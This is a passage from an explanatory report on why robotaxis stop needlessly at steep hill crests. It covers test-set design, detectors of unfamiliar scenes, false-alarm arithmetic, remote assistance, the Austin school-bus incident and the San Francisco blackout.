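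Before going further, the engineers set aside 50 crests for the final test, including 4 of the 12 where cars braked. They hold back all recordings of each of these crests because two recordings of the same hill may be almost identical. If one were in the training data and the other in the test, the network could pass by memorizing the hill.

They then search the rest of the archive for images in which sky fills the lane ahead. The search would also find crests missing from the elevation data, such as humps on bridges and ramps in car parks. Some results would be false matches, such as puddles that reflect the sky. Others would show roads that actually end, for example at a quay or an unfinished bridge. The engineers should keep the images of roads that end in the training data, with the correct labels. Otherwise the network might learn that it is always safe to drive towards the sky, and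 the car would no longer stop needlessly at crests but would miss real hazards.

Next, they simulate 40 versions of each crest, combining five gradients, four kinds of light, and either a clear road or a stalled van beyond the crest. Running the old software on scenes that differ only in gradient would show whether the slope itself causes the braking.

Engineers can check the geometry of a generated hill even if nobody has recorded a similar one. On a 15% climb to a sharp crest, for example, a camera 1.5 m above the road should first capture the level street beyond it from 10 m away, and a lidar 2 m up should detect it from about 13 m. If the street appears much earlier in the simulation, the network would be training on a hill with the wrong shape.

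The engineers then retrain the network on a mix of data from the real crests, the simulated crests and ordinary driving. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* examines how driving models can forget earlier skills when developers retrain them on new data. Because of this risk, the engineers also need to repeat older tests. Motional simulates scenes from its logs to look for such side effects before it puts new software in its cars.

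Finally, suppose the new software drives over each of the 50 reserved crests 20 times without stopping needlessly. This would be weak evidence of a repair, because the old software stopped needlessly only about once in 3,300 crossings and would have had a 74% chance of passing the same 1,000-crossing test. By the rule of three, the engineers would need about 10,000 crossings without a needless stop to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower than the old one.

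It would be quicker to run both versions of the software in simulations of the four reserved crests where the cars had braked. The old version has to brake again in these simulations. Otherwise they have not reproduced the failure, and a smooth crossing by the new version would not show that the failure was fixed.

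## What the car and its operator do when a scene is unfamiliar

Retraining takes time, and the cars keep driving in the meantime. If a car climbs towards a steep crest unlike anything in its training data, its software has a few seconds to recognise that the scene is unfamiliar and choose a safe response, perhaps with advice from a person. The company can make a lasting repair only later, and only if it learns of the problem.

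### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A network trained to label road, sky and vehicles will label every image it receives, however strange. Developers therefore need a separate check that estimates how unfamiliar an image is.

One option is to measure how far the image is from the training images. Comparing pixels would be useless, because a slight movement of the camera changes nearly all of them. Schmidt and colleagues compare features instead, which are the numbers a network computes partway through processing an image. Their detector averages each feature over the whole picture to get a list of numbers, Z′, and does the same for every training image. It then finds the 50th-closest training image, Z₍₅₀₎, and computes

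s = −‖Z′ − Z₍₅₀₎‖².

The score falls as the distance grows, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is below a chosen threshold. Because the detector measures distance to the 50th-closest training image, a few odd training images can't make a strange scene look familiar. A second version fits a smooth density to the training images and raises an alarm where that density is low.

Averaging over the picture discards where things are. At a crest, the road and sky are ordinary and only their arrangement is unusual, so Z′ might be close to its value for a flat street with a lot of sky.

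Another option is an ensemble, a group of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting points. Training pulls the networks towards the same answers on familiar images, but they may disagree on others. If network m gives a probability pₘ that the road continues, and p̄ is the average over M networks, their disagreement is

(1/M) × Σ(pₘ − p̄)².

Estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a disagreement of 0.1. Five estimates of 0.05 give zero, even if the road does continue.

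Developers can also train a network to compress an image and rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild only the kinds of images in its training data, so a large reconstruction error between an image x and its rebuilt copy x̂, ‖x − x̂‖², suggests that x is unlike the training images. This check might also miss a crest, because plain tarmac and clear sky are easy to rebuild in any arrangement.

### How well a detector worked

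Schmidt and colleagues trained their networks on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather, and tested whether the detector could tell other images apart from these. The table shows results for the density version. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The ranking score is the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns give the ranking scores for a simpler method applied to two networks, U3HS and P2F. This method averages a network's own uncertainty over all pixels.

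| Unfamiliar images | False-alarm rate | Ranking score | U3HS uncertainty | P2F uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.8% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 64.1% | 84.5% | 50.2% | 66.0% |
| Cityscapes with rain | 4.5% | 99.1% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 0.6% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| Fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.3% | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |

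The density detector did best on images from other datasets, which differ from Cityscapes in their cameras as well as their streets. It may have been partly detecting the change of camera. A robotaxi uses the same cameras on a steep hill as on a flat street, so the detector would have no such change to detect.

The poor result for fog may matter less than it seems, because the fog that was hardest to detect also harmed P2F's accuracy the least. The false-alarm rate was 84% in the lightest fog and 7% in the thickest, while P2F's accuracy at labelling pixels was 75.8 in the lightest and 68.5 in the thickest. However, the researchers tested only three levels of one kind of weather, which is not enough to establish a general rule.

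A newer result suggests that harmful scenes can also be hard to detect. In *CLAP*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined features inside driving models at particular places, such as a construction zone. Images from the same place clustered together, but those with good and bad plans were mixed, so a detector based on distance could miss many of the bad plans. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of features from an early layer, and the two groups might separate more clearly elsewhere in the network.

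### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million scenes include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary scenes. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

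Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 0.3%, only about 3% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary scenes.

If the car checks one scene per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 36 false alarms per hour. Requiring ten alarms in a row would remove most of them if the errors were independent, but consecutive images are so similar that the same error is likely to persist.

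Whether such a detector is useful depends on what the car does after an alarm. If the car only saves a clip for later review, false alarms do little harm, even when reviewers have to go through about 106 clips for each unfamiliar scene they find. But passengers wouldn't want to ride in a car that braked hard at every alarm.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

A network's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Networks usually turn raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the only options are "road" and "obstacle", the probability of an obstacle is

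1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the obstacle score minus the road score. A difference of 2.5 gives 92%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The formula doesn't depend on how many similar images the network has trained on. An unusual image can produce extreme scores, so the network may become more confident as images get stranger. It also has to divide 100% between the two options, even when neither fits.

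U3HS did badly on images of Indian roads. Its ranking score of 9.5% means that, about nine times out of ten, the network was less uncertain about an Indian image than about an ordinary one. Schmidt and colleagues blame the averaging, which hides patterns in the picture, and the lack of unfamiliar images in training.

The other checks can fail too. In the simulated test, the photograph of a road on a wall would have had many of the features of a real road. The models in an ensemble trained on the same streets might all have classified it as one, and a reconstruction network could probably have rebuilt it. The checks might also fail at the crest, and the car would then brake for an imaginary obstacle without raising an alarm.

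### Slowing down and checking the map

If the detector raises an alarm as the car nears the crest, slowing down is sensible because it does little harm even if the alarm is false. The hidden road is a reason to slow down anyway, and if the car creeps forward, the far slope comes into view over the last few metres.

A map that stores road heights can show that the street continues beyond a crest, but not whether it is clear. With that information, the car can creep over the crest while it looks for hazards on the far side.

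Developers can also check the network's plan against explicit rules. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds such a check to a planner called DiffusionDrive, and also changes the planner's training to penalise leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. While the car drives, the check takes the planner's preferred path, creates variations with slightly different headings, speeds and positions, and adds the planner's second and third choices. It scores all of these using a map and the predicted movements of other road users, then selects the safest.

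DriveSafer reduced catastrophic failures from 653 to 340 on 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. The benchmark counts a plan as catastrophic if it leads to a collision, leaves the road or goes in the wrong direction. Most of the reduction was in plans that left the road, which fell from 448 to 154. The collision-avoidance score hardly changed, rising from 98.2 to 98.3. This makes sense, since a map shows where the road is but not where pedestrians will go.

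Sural and Rajkumar have not tested DriveSafer on a real car, and they report only the combined effect of the new training and the check. The check assumes the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane. The check would probably do little to prevent a needless stop at a crest, because stopping there breaks none of the rules that determine a catastrophic score. If the planner's top three paths all stop, small variations on the first will stop too.

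### Why stopping near a crest is dangerous

Stopping is the usual last resort, but if the car stops just past a crest, drivers climbing behind it may not see it in time. Where a 25% climb meets an equally steep descent at a sharp crest, a driver 20 m before the crest, with eyes 1.1 m above the road, can't see a car 1.5 m tall if it is more than about 3 m past the crest. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 m before braking.

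If the car stops below the top of a hill, drivers behind can see it, but drivers on the far side can't. On a two-lane street, anyone who pulls out to pass it enters the oncoming lane without being able to see what is coming over the hill, and an oncoming driver gets almost no warning. It would be safer for the car to pull over to the kerb well below the crest, but this may no longer be possible if the software triggers the stop only a few metres from the top.

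### Remote assistance

The car can also request help from a person. Waymo's remote staff receive live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. At the crest, they would see the same image of tarmac and sky that the network receives, but most people would immediately recognise a hill.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The agents respond only when the software requests help and don't watch the cars continuously. If 1,000 cars requested help after every alarm from the detector in the example, they would send 36,000 false requests an hour, and each agent would receive one every seven seconds.

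Companies generally say that their staff give advice and the vehicle decides whether to follow it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's self-driving trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's letter to the senator, published with Interiano's, describes staff tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one example, a Waymo car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also says that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

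The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said it had used the tool only in training. None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would disclose how often staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much driverless service depends on remote staff.

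The car can reject advice from remote staff, but that offers limited protection when its software can't resolve the question itself. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

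The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain the agent's answer. But it shows that the software can reject a suggested path more easily than an answer to its question. It can compare a path with the positions of the cyclists it detects. If it is unsure whether a bus's signals are active and asks a person, it has little basis for rejecting the reply. The Waymo in Atlanta that stayed sideways across a road despite an agent's suggestions shows the opposite risk, that a car able to reject bad advice can also reject good advice.

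### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the cars' problems that day did not come from a general failure to recognise them.

Sometimes, however, a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed at around noon, and the cars had few problems for several hours. From about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests than usual. Some waited at dark junctions for an answer and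 added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

A queue like this can grow quickly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. As an invented example, suppose 70 agents need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. Waits stay short if 130 requests arrive each minute, but if 150 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. A modest increase in requests can therefore cause a traffic jam, even though asking for help is a useful precaution.

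Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times in the area that day. Waymo says that not all of these stops were at dark signals and that other traffic caused some. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. There were only 829 cars in the area, which averages about two stops per car.

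The authority also reports consequences that are missing from Waymo's account. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. Emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes to reach the company, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

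Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That is mostly persuasive, since the software recognised the signals and waited as instructed. But those instructions were also part of the system's design. A city official or passenger would have no reason to care whether the fault lay in the car or the staffing plan.

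Some stalled cars also blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. The center notes that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the trouble to the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to dark junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in a marked region are less cautious and send fewer requests, which should shorten queues but also gives people fewer chances to correct the cars' mistakes.

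These changes address large blackouts anywhere, as long as Waymo knows about them. An earthquake or a citywide flood could produce a surge of requests about other problems, but the alert Waymo describes counts only requests about dark signals. Waymo has also trained more hotline staff and begun to prioritise urgent problems, which should help in any emergency.

### Repairing one place or every similar scene

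Even if the car at the crest eventually gets moving, its operator still has to prevent the next stop. The quickest response is to send cars along another street. This protects passengers the same day, but the software remains just as likely to stop at a similar crest elsewhere. The operator can also exclude a whole class of roads, as Waymo did when it stopped using freeways, but this makes the service less useful and still doesn't fix the software.

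Engineers could keep the street open by editing the map to mark the crest with the road's true height and a suitable approach speed. Every car in the fleet would receive the correction, but it would help only at that hill. If engineers used elevation data to mark every steep crest in the city, they could cover most similar cases, apart from crests that the data misses.

A software update can in principle fix a whole class of failures, but it is harder to verify than a local repair such as suspending service. In December 2025, Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said its software update of 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin car passed a bus less than two months later. It stopped at first,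 so the update may have helped, but the repair also depended on the remote agent giving the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues designed CLAP to correct a driving model's planning one place at a time. Cars upload recordings of a stretch of road where the model plans badly. A server uses them to train a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that goes into the model alongside the camera images, and other cars download it when they reach that stretch. The model doesn't change, so a correction for one street can't make driving worse on another.

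To train the prompt, the server first looks for a direction in feature space that separates the difficult images from the normal ones. It then adjusts the prompt, mainly along that direction, to improve the planned paths on difficult images, with a penalty for changing how the model represents normal ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested CLAP on recordings from 42 difficult places. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over four seconds.

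| Model | Difficult images, before | Difficult images, after | Normal images, before | Normal images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 2.13 | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 2.12 | 1.80 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The error on difficult images fell by an average of 24%. Part of that could be a selection effect, because images counted as difficult only if the original model did badly on them, and almost any change might then look like an improvement. But a random change would also have increased the error on normal images, and that error fell slightly. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether a car would drive better.

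Using a separate prompt for each place also worked better than sharing one. In an earlier test at four places, with a simpler kind of prompt, separate prompts cut the error on difficult images by 16.9%, while a shared prompt cut it by 9.8% and made normal driving 5% worse. Written warnings, such as a notice of construction ahead, increased the error on difficult images in all three models, though only by about 1 cm in ReCogDrive.

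A prompt trained for one location can work less well there when conditions change. When the researchers altered the test images to show rain or dusk, ReCogDrive's error with CLAP rose from 1.43 m to 1.88 m. Adding similarly altered images to the training reduced the error to 1.29 m, although real rain may be harder to handle than edited images. A prompt trained around temporary roadworks could also become misleading once the roadworks end.

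Engineers could train a prompt for the crest on recordings of human drivers going over it. Another steep street two blocks away would need its own recordings, and the company might not know to collect them until a car had stopped there too.
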